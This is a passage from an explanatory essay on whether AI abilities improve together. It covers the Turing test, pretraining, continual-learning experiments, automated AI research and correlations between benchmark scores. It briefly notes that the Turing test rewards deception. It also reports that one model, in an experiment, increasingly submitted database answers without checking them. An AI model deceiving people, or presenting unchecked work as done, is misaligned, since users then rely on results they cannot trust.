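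Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen produced much stronger evidence in 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. When it had only a brief instruction and no character to play, they chose it 36% of the time.

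Yampolskiy argued that a machine that passes the Turing test can solve any problem that people can. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025 but could not solve every such problem. Its successor, GPT-5, came out later that year and still failed many longer software tasks and misread most analog clocks.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) summarises the objections to the Turing test that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had already raised in 1995. A machine may pass only because the interrogator didn't ask informative enough questions. The test also rewards deception, and even people fail it under some conditions. These objections suggest that the test was always a poor measure of general intelligence. If so, Yampolskiy was wrong to choose it as the first AI-complete problem.

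### Pretraining improved many language tasks at once

The history of language models offers the best evidence for something like AI-completeness. Until about 2018, researchers usually built a different system for each language task, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Pretraining* replaced much of this work. Developers first train a model to predict words in a large body of text, then adapt it to particular tasks.

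OpenAI's first GPT model set records on nine of the 12 tasks its developers tried in 2018. A few months later, Google's BERT set records on 11 tasks, with only a small layer added for each. In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without further training, given a description and a few examples in its input.

Predicting text also resembles the target of a formal reduction, because a simple encoder can turn almost any written task into a text to continue. To make GPT-2 summarise an article in 2019, OpenAI's researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after it and let the model continue. The encoder worked, but the model was too weak to summarise well, and its summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article.

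Pretraining therefore shows that AI systems for different tasks can lack the same capability. Many specialised systems lacked broad knowledge of language and the world, and one method supplied it to all of them. Shapiro's premise that language encodes nearly all human knowledge helps explain why this worked. But his conclusion was about a program that uses language as well as a native speaker, and the early pretrained models fell well short of that.

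Pretraining did not bring every language task to human level at the same time. GPT-3 came close to the best specialised systems at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Later models closed many such gaps. Most of the early tests used short texts and answers that a computer could score automatically, so their joint improvement is weak evidence about work without those features. Controlled training experiments are a better guide to how far gains on some tasks spread to others.

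The pattern is closest to Ethan Mollick's forecast that AI will master tasks in clusters. Neither Shapiro nor the Jargon File had identified next-word prediction as the problem to solve, so a forecaster in 1995 could not have used the list of AI-complete problems to predict what would produce the large joint improvement.

### Were the solved versions too easy?

A defender of AI-completeness can reply that machines solved weaker problems than researchers had in mind. Microsoft's system translated news well one sentence at a time, RoBERTa answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.5 fooled people for five minutes. The full problems would include translating any document as well as an expert and talking for hours with a skilled interrogator.

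The reply fails for chess, because Deep Blue beat the world champion at the full game. It has some force for translation, because Bar-Hillel asked for high quality in 1960, long before anyone could have chosen that standard to exclude neural networks. The Turing test falls between the two. Turing himself used five minutes in his prediction, but he did not say that successful imitation for that long would prove general intelligence.

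The claim that translation requires general intelligence can't be disproved if people switch to a harder version of the problem whenever a machine solves it. Yampolskiy wrote that answering stand-alone questions was already within reach of IBM's Watson, which had beaten champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that only questions that draw on earlier ones were AI-complete. Shapiro described a similar habit across the whole field, complaining that AI "is left with only its failures". Many people stopped regarding symbolic integration programs as AI once one could do as well as first-year calculus students.

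Setting the standard in advance avoids this. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and they agreed that each of three judges would conduct two-hour interviews. If a machine passes under those rules but still can't do many ordinary jobs, that will show that even a demanding conversation test does not require general intelligence.

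The strongest versions of these problems may be AI-complete, but the reason provides little evidence about timing. If "translation" includes every text that any expert could translate, it includes texts that require specialist knowledge of surgery, law or the slang of one small town. A machine would finish the task only when it could translate the hardest of them. That date is the latest of many, like the date of the last of the 100 tasks in the earlier model, so it would be late whether AI mastered the other texts in the same month or over the previous 20 years.

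## Whether continual learning or automated AI research would close the remaining gaps

Few forecasters still expect that solving one classic AI problem, such as translation, would lead to solutions to all the others, but many now expect continual learning or automated AI research to have a similar effect. *Continual learning* means acquiring lasting skills and knowledge from experience after training has ended. If AI fails at most of its remaining tasks because it can't do this, one advance could close many gaps together. Automated AI research could also close the gaps quickly, even if they had unrelated causes, because AI systems could work on all of them at once and much faster than people.

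### How AI systems retain experience

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and on its context, the text it is currently processing. Developers usually freeze the weights before release. After that, the model can use its earlier work only if its context contains a record of it.

The *harness*, the program that runs the model and connects it to tools, can keep the whole conversation in the model's context, save notes between sessions, or retrieve relevant files from a store. But the context has a maximum length, and the harness typically replaces a conversation that grows too long with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed improvements he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reasons for them. He also found that a model helping him write an essay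 picked up his style and began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost what it had picked up when the session ended.

### Why developers rarely update the weights after release

One reason is forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning at work, traces the problem to 1989 experiments showing that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before.

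A simple update shows how this happens. Let *θ* stand for the weights and *L*ₙₑw for the model's error on a new example. Training moves the weights a small step, of size *η*, in the direction that reduces the error:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*ₙₑw

The error on an older task then changes by approximately −*η*(∇*L*ₒₗd · ∇*L*ₙₑw), so performance on that task improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposing directions. Because the same weights serve every task, an update that helps the model process one firm's invoices could damage an ability that nobody retests. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones.

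Each update also costs money. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that a firm needs training infrastructure and must repeat its performance and safety tests after every update. If each customer has its own weights, the developer has to repeat those tests for each customer.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Patel that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning could work in a similar way, but that current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also suspects that ordinary fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would fix the problems Patel had using models for his podcast, and that AI companies have not made this easy to do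 because they can make bigger gains elsewhere.

Some companies already sell a version of continual learning. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the start-up Trajectory takes a customer's copy of an open model, collects data on how well it performs in the customer's software, and uses the data to retrain it. Customers include Harvey, which uses the platform to teach its models the finer points of contract analysis.

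### Patel's disagreement with Bricken

Patel compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become, because learning to play requires trying, listening and adjusting.

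This is why Patel rejects Trenton Bricken's forecast that companies could automate white-collar work within five years just by collecting data on each task. He accepts that this would automate many tasks, but he estimates that it would automate less than 25% of white-collar employment because he thinks the models still could not "operate as actual employees". His editors became good by noticing many small things about his channel and audience, and he doubts that anyone would build a separate training environment for each part of their work.

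The disagreement therefore depends on how much of a job a company can specify in advance. Bricken's plan works well for tasks that thousands of firms do in much the same way, because they can share the cost of the data. It works less well for one employer's preferences, which may also change. Neither man offers a count of the two kinds of work. Patel's 25% is a judgement based on probably more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast.

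Bricken expects the gaps to close as companies pay for the data, while Patel expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI once it can learn continually, partly because many copies of a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learn. But Patel also expects companies to release a flawed early version, which would spread the change over a longer period.

### What the shared-cause view predicts

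If the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle, AI should fail mostly at work that people have to learn on the job. Those failures should become less common together once AI can learn on the job too.

The scope of these predictions depends on what counts as learning. Notes and retrieved files can supply facts about a workplace, such as where a firm keeps its records, whereas Patel's saxophone player has to acquire a skill. An AI that could pick up any skill with as little practice as a person needs could eventually learn nearly everything people do, including reading clocks. This is close to Stuart Shapiro's old idea of an ultimate learning machine. Even then, some skills would take longer to practise than others, so AI would not master them all at the same time.

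Experiments in 2026 mostly tested the more modest kind of learning, in which an AI becomes familiar with a particular workplace or set of tools.

### Gains from experience differ greatly between tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the AI answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables had obscure names, and scored higher if it needed fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the researchers changed the database, so some of what the AI had learned was wrong.

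They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. If *R*ₘ is the average score with memory, *R*₀ the average without it and *R*ₘₐₓ the maximum possible, the normalized gain is

*G* = (*R*ₘ − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

A gain of 100% would mean experience had removed the whole shortfall. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4%. It did better than more elaborate memory systems, one of which cost twice as much to run and gained 8.6%.

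The best system clearly learned in sales forecasting and monitoring radio channels, but hardly at all in poker, programming or studies of disease outbreaks. Experts had confirmed that the outbreak studies contained patterns worth learning, but the AI systems seemed to follow misleading correlations instead. Someone who blames most failures on the lack of continual learning can reply that these systems did not really have it. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates a model's weights, and newer models may learn more.

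In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues did update the weights. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored those attempts before letting it learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. They updated the weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. They taught the model through context by showing it records of its earlier attempts.

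The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns use the context method with the best average, which keeps successful attempts until the space for them is full.

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one code library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
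| Fixing queries to a financial database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Learning through context eliminated about 48% of the failures in file management but only 6% of those on the database. If missing experience caused most failures everywhere, it should have helped more evenly. The training method also mattered. A second way of updating the weights, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that was given extra information, lowered the average success rate to 27.1%.

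Learning also introduced a new kind of error. With past attempts in its context, the model spent less time exploring, which usually helped. But on the database it increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking.

These results probably understate what a large model could learn. But the model tested had automatic grades and 16 attempts at each task, while Patel's editors get a few comments on a finished video. So the experiment provides little evidence about how well weight updates would work with the feedback available in an ordinary office.

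### Many failures remain when AI has the relevant knowledge

Tablan and colleagues tested learning from more realistic feedback, using 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The baseline AI could search about 700 policy documents but learned nothing between attempts. Other versions could also write rules for themselves after each conversation and look them up later. With Mistral Large, an open model, being told only whether each attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline. Seeing the correct sequence of actions after a failure raised it to 2.6 times the baseline.

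The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Because the AI attempted the same tasks four times, the second result shows that it could often reuse a correction on an identical task, which is easier than applying it to a new one. Even with corrections, it solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline version never solved, and it failed the other 62 on all four attempts.

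In an earlier test on the same bank, researchers put the essential documents into the models' instructions, and the best models still solved only about 40% of the tasks. Missing knowledge clearly caused some failures, but these models often failed for other reasons too.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers a wider range of jobs. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer maintains an older chip design, first working out which later bug fixes affect it and eventually writing warnings for customers. The AI must satisfy every item on an assignment's checklist, about 27 on average, before it can start the next assignment. Its weights stay frozen, but the harness can keep notes across tasks.

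The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, and it completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It had a second chance at each assignment, with feedback on what had gone wrong. Without the second chance, it completed 42.2% of the assignments.

The low rate for whole tasks could result from the risk of failing each assignment, compounded over five assignments, rather than from an inability to build on experience. A worker with a 75% chance of passing each assignment, whatever it remembered, would finish all five about 24% of the time. Separating the two explanations would take a second run in which the harness starts each task without notes from earlier ones. The first assignments provide some evidence because they do not depend on earlier work in the same task, and the median system failed 37.5% of them even with a second chance. Remembering the previous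 assignment would not fix those failures, but a lack of learning could still lie behind some of them, since a human expert might pass thanks to years of similar work.

Greenblatt reached a similar view without these tests. In June 2025 he wrote that something other than an inability to learn on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. He thought models failed at software engineering mainly because they worked poorly on their own or became confused. Models have improved greatly since then, but the later experiments still support his wider point that AI fails for several reasons.

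### How automated research could close unrelated gaps

An *AI 2027* co-author replied to Patel that automated research would bring continual learning sooner. He put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. He expected AI to surpass human programmers first and then speed up research so much that a method otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within months. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, companies retrain their models on records of real work, weekly at first and later daily, and then find a better method.

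The argument holds even if the remaining tasks have nothing in common. If AI could do the work of thousands of good researchers, it could collect data for tax returns and fix clock reading at the same time. In the model described earlier, each task would keep its own obstacle, *eᵢ*, but AI would overcome the obstacles in less time. Greenblatt expects fully automated AI research to come before AI can learn from as few examples as the best people do. Developers can make up for slow learning with huge amounts of practice, then copy the trained model as often as they like.

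The AI researcher Daniel Paleka expects automation to feel abrupt to most workers. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka (2025) argues that leading AI companies are trying to automate only their own job, AI research, and have little reason to work on others yet, except to earn or raise money. Since they work on AI research all the time, he expects its automation to advance fairly steadily. A teacher or novelist would see little change for longer, then a sudden improvement in AI's ability to do their work when the companies turned to other jobs. He expects public models to perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research for a year or two.

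Paleka divides the history of AI into periods according to whether developers targeted particular abilities. Before large-scale training on internet text, they did. From 2019 to 2023, models improved at many things nobody had targeted. Developers now choose specific data and training environments again. He thinks reinforcement learning may produce another round of general gains, but a smaller one, because the remaining abilities are more specialised and less related.

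In his account, AI masters many tasks at about the same time because companies have postponed work on all of them. That requires the tasks to be fairly easy once someone tries. Patel's example of computer use doesn't fit this view well, because companies have worked on it and it still lagged behind programming in 2025. Patel attributes the lag to a lack of recorded examples and to attempts that take hours to produce a result.

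### Whether AI has accelerated AI research

AI companies report that their models do a rapidly growing share of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

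As of September, however, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If that figure is a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole process would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. AI could also help people with the rest, but they would need time to check what it did.

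Kirgis and colleagues provide independent evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a general success rate, and later models may do better, but these cases show why the amount of code an AI writes is a poor measure of how much research it can replace.

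In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, a newsletter of 7 November, Linford (2026) reported that evaluators now say Anthropic's pace has doubled. This would supersede the September finding if the evaluators' own figures confirm it and the faster pace lasts. Linford also reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 by its third day. This is impressive research, but proving a conjecture doesn't require laboratory work or dealing with customers.

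Zvi writes in the newsletter *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested another way to follow progress by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It could reveal faster improvement in general, but not whether AI was closing separate gaps. Zvi's impression was that GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

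### Tasks that need real-world data or slow experiments

Faster research helps least where researchers have to wait. Suppose a gap would take *W* years to close at today's pace, and a fraction *f* of that time goes on things AI cannot hurry, such as observing patients or wearing out a machine part. If AI does everything else *k* times faster, the gap takes

*T* = *W*(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

If two gaps would each take five years to close without automated research, they could still differ in how much of that time is spent waiting, which faster research doesn't shorten. If waiting takes up 10% of the time for one gap and 80% for the other, making the rest of the work ten times faster would close the first in just under a year and the second in about four. AI would then master the two tasks about three years apart instead of together. Automated research can therefore spread out when tasks are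 mastered, even as it speeds up progress on all of them.

Ege Erdil's objection, that automated researchers would still have to wait for data, is strongest for tasks with a high *f*. Patel, borrowing a comparison from the company Mechanize, points out that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power. He thinks developers face a similar shortage of data for computer use. AI could respond by building millions of practice programs for itself, as Greenblatt expects it to do for many skills, and this should work best when a program can check the result. It would work less well for a nurse's judgement about a frightened patient, because a simulation would be only as good as existing knowledge of how patients behave.

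Some slow processes delay the benefits of AI without delaying its abilities. Mollick, on One Useful Thing, notes that even if AI found promising drugs ten times faster, clinical trials would still have to recruit and monitor patients, and American regulators require people to review the applications. An AI could therefore match any chemist at designing drugs years before patients received the drugs it designed. The trials would delay the AI's mastery of drug design only if it needed their results to learn.

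## How strongly AI scores on different tests are correlated

If a few missing abilities cause most of AI's failures, a model that gains one of them should improve on many tests at once. Studies comparing models' scores across tests consistently find that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers disagree about why, and the correlation is weaker evidence about the remaining tasks than it seems.

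### Rank correlation, principal components and the general factor

The table gives invented scores, in percent, for five models on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 6 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 12 |
| E | 90 | 85 | 11 |

A *rank correlation* compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores how far apart their scores are. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, and *n* is the number of models, then

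*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The orders for mathematics and programming differ only in the order of A and B, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. It is 0.8 between mathematics and clock reading, and 0.6 between programming and clock reading.

*Principal component analysis* replaces the separate test scores with weighted sums of them. The analyst first rescales each test's scores to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so three tests have a total variance of 3. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance. For the correlations above, it weights mathematics by 0.62, programming by 0.57 and clock reading by 0.54, and has a variance of 2.54, or 85% of the total.

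Researchers call a component a *general factor* when it accounts for much of the variance and all its weights are positive. Charles Spearman proposed such a factor for human intelligence in 1904, after noticing that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. *Factor analysis*, a related method, sets aside the variation specific to each test and analyses only the variation the tests share.

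A general factor can be strong even when some tests are nearly solved and others barely begun. In the invented scores, the best model reads only 12% of the clocks correctly, but multiplying every clock score by seven would leave the correlations and the 85% unchanged. Even if a single ability underlies all the tasks, AI could master the easiest one years before the hardest.

### Epoch AI's correlations and capability index

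Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between tests in its database, using a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps the last two figures, but the difference between them is small either way. Some individual correlations are rough, because when two tests share only five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking changes the correlation by at least 0.1.

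Because of this broad agreement, Epoch AI combines the tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on 41 tests, but most models have scores on only some of them, so Epoch AI estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' capability together, using the logistic curve described earlier.

Epoch AI can compare two models that have no test in common by using a third model that has taken both tests. Suppose the third model scores 95% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. With a slope of *a* = 0.2, those scores imply that the hard test is about 15 points more difficult. An old model that has taken only the easy test and scores 50% has a capability equal to that test's difficulty. A new model that has taken only the hard test and scores 80% is about 7 points above that test's difficulty, and so about 22 points above the old model. Linking many tests in this way lets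 the index cover periods much longer than the useful life of any one test.

The method assumes that a single number is enough. Greg Burnham examined that assumption in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He found that the index's predicted scores are very close to the actual scores. He then ran a principal component analysis on tests created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores each. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are.

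The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of using software, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. Burnham thinks this matches Anthropic's priorities, because the company had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

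### Other studies of the general factor

Other researchers have also found a dominant factor, including David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in an early study published in 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeats the analysis on newer models before proposing new tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether "economic" tests, which imitate paid work, measure anything that academic tests miss. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) investigates how much of the factor is due to model size.

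| Study | Sample | Share held by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | about 66% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79.4% of variance |
| Kearns | models on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 72% of the variance the tests share |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first component's share of the variance depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, that share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With no correlation, it would be 25% for four tests but only 8% for twelve. The units also differ between samples. A configuration in Zhu's data is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times.

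#### Zhu's tests of economic benchmarks

Zhu used scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Four of the twelve tests were economic, including a test of customer service at a bank and GDPval, which consists of professional work assignments. Zhu set the pass marks for each hypothesis before analysing the scores.

Two of the predictions failed. The first was that adjusting for release date would lower the general factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so the narrow miss means little. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the share fell by 24 points.

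Zhu's other failed prediction is more informative. It was that the economic tests would form their own factor after the same adjustment. Only the general factor was larger than the factors that appear by chance in random data of the same size, which was Zhu's test for how many factors to keep. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the economic tests did cluster, but the three factors were still closely related.

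Zhu also predicted models' scores on each economic test from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The improvement was about as large for academic tests, and it disappeared when Zhu used decision-tree methods. In this sample, the models that lead on academic tests mostly also lead on tests of paid work, though they may still do that work less well than people.

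#### How much of the factor is size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in language models' scores is largely a proxy for size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes small and large models will show strong correlations even if the tests measure separate abilities. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the improvement expected from size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but models that do better than expected for their size on one test still tend to do so on others.

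In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and point out that many are modified versions or mixtures of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Of the six possible structures compared, the one that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each test.

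### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it has. He divided models into four periods and compared their scores on the same four tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share held by the first component |
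|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks models improved evenly in the second period because all developers took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more data. He attributes the later decline to specialisation.

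He cautions that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. He took the seven models from the previous period and shuffled their scores on each test to destroy any relationship between tests. The first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in 20. With only four models, chance could produce that figure even more easily, so little can be concluded from it.

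The decline between the second and third periods has better support. On five tests, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer regards this as a real divergence between models. The share may also have fallen because leading models were approaching full marks on some tests. Score differences near the top of a test are small and partly random, which weakens correlations even if the models' underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

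Krakauer also reports that removing the general factor leaves mostly negative correlations, averaging −0.24, and concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing a general factor produces negative correlations automatically, because a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests, the expected average is about −0.25. Better evidence of specialisation comes from the two pairs of tests that remain clearly positively correlated, which are MATH with GPQA (doctoral-level science) and GSM8K with HumanEval.

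Zhu's later data are also evidence against a collapse, because they include many reasoning models and the first component still explains 79.4% of the variance. However, Zhu pooled models from different dates, which tends to raise that share.

### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is increase that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and each takes different work to improve, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

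To see why both worlds produce the same scores, write model *i*'s score on test *j* as

*S*ᵢⱼ = *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *b*ⱼ is how strongly the test score depends on the general factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. In the deep world, *g*ᵢ is the model's underlying ability. In the contingent world, it could be how much effort the model's developer has put into improving it across all fields. A company that doubles its budget for mathematics, programming and law will produce a general factor even if progress in one field never helps another.

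Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models equally strong in mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, but notes that they might spend this way even if the training also improved other skills.

He suggests testing an unusual ability that developers have not trained for and checking whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for it. Tests that leading models fail also attract more attention, which could make failures on unusual tests seem more common than they are. Training experiments are more direct, because researchers can choose what to train a model on and then measure what else improves.

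The reason scores are correlated affects how AI will progress on tasks that nobody has targeted. In the deep world, the next general advance should help with them too. In the contingent world, Burnham expects AI to keep improving broadly only while growth and investment let developers pay for each improvement. Even then, AI could master many tasks within a few years, as Trenton Bricken predicts, but tasks with no test and few customers would probably come last.

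### Other reasons scores rise together

Pooling old and new models makes almost any two tests look correlated. Epoch AI points out that its data on METR's time horizons run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly every test. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each test. After he removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component's share of the variance across five tests fell from 90% to 77% and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so date explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

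Whether to remove the trend depends on the question. Someone choosing between two current models wants to know if the one that writes better code will also write better contracts, so progress over time is a distraction. A forecaster should keep the trend because it includes the progress being forecast, but it doesn't show that AI will reach human level on two tests at the same time.

Language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If that text covers chemistry and law well but rarely describes how to repair a boiler, every model will tend to be good at chemistry and law and bad at boiler repair. Models trained on more of it will improve at both chemistry and law, even if the two draw on different knowledge. Because developers know which published tests their customers follow, they have reason to improve their models' scores on all of them. Neither effect would extend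 to work that is missing from both the text and the tests.

The correlation may depend most on which tests are chosen. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of 11 standard tests, but the picture version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to put much weight on either number, but the second suggests that a set of mostly text problems can miss an ability that people rely on.

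The same study found that people and models often struggle with different parts of a task. In the token search, people did worse when they had to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of their moves, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled in roughly the same conditions as people.

### Predicting success on tasks that no model can do

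Scores on different tests are correlated strongly enough that a model's answers to a few questions can predict its scores on many tests. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested 65 models on 163 sets of questions. From a new model's answers to only 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other sets with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The method worked better when it modeled several abilities instead of one. The main analysis left out reasoning models.

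The method requires estimates of how hard the other questions are, which come from the results of 55 models that have already answered them. It couldn't estimate the difficulty of a task that all 55 models failed, because their scores would show that the task was beyond them but not by how much.

The ADeLe Team identifies a related problem with factor analysis. An ability that every model in a sample lacks, or that all of them have equally, cannot explain differences between those models, so it will not appear as a factor. This seriously limits what factor analysis can show about whether the last tasks share a missing capability, since current models would all lack it. For example, if no model could learn on the job, their scores could contain a strong general factor but no sign that this missing ability held back most of the remaining work.

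The team's alternative, ADeLe, starts from the tasks rather than differences between models. It rates each question on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention, and knowledge of particular sciences. Researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand, and use the results to predict whether it will answer new questions correctly.

The predictor's accuracy for 15 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task it had not seen. Accuracy here is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy was somewhat higher, at 0.78 to 0.88, on new questions from familiar tasks.

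Because people define the scales in advance, ADeLe can rate a task that no model can do. If most of the tasks AI still can't do rated high on the same one or two demands, that would support the shared-cause view, while high ratings on many different demands would support the long tail. But the list of 18 demands could omit the one that matters, and the published results cover only language models released by early 2025. The first version also doesn't extend to images or robots.

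Models can be jagged even if they have only one to three underlying abilities, though the ADeLe Team argues that these two claims are inconsistent. The number of abilities comes from factor analysis, which compares models with each other, whereas jaggedness is judged by comparing models with people. In the invented table, one component accounts for most of the differences between the models, even though they are very uneven by human standards.

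### Placing people on the same scale

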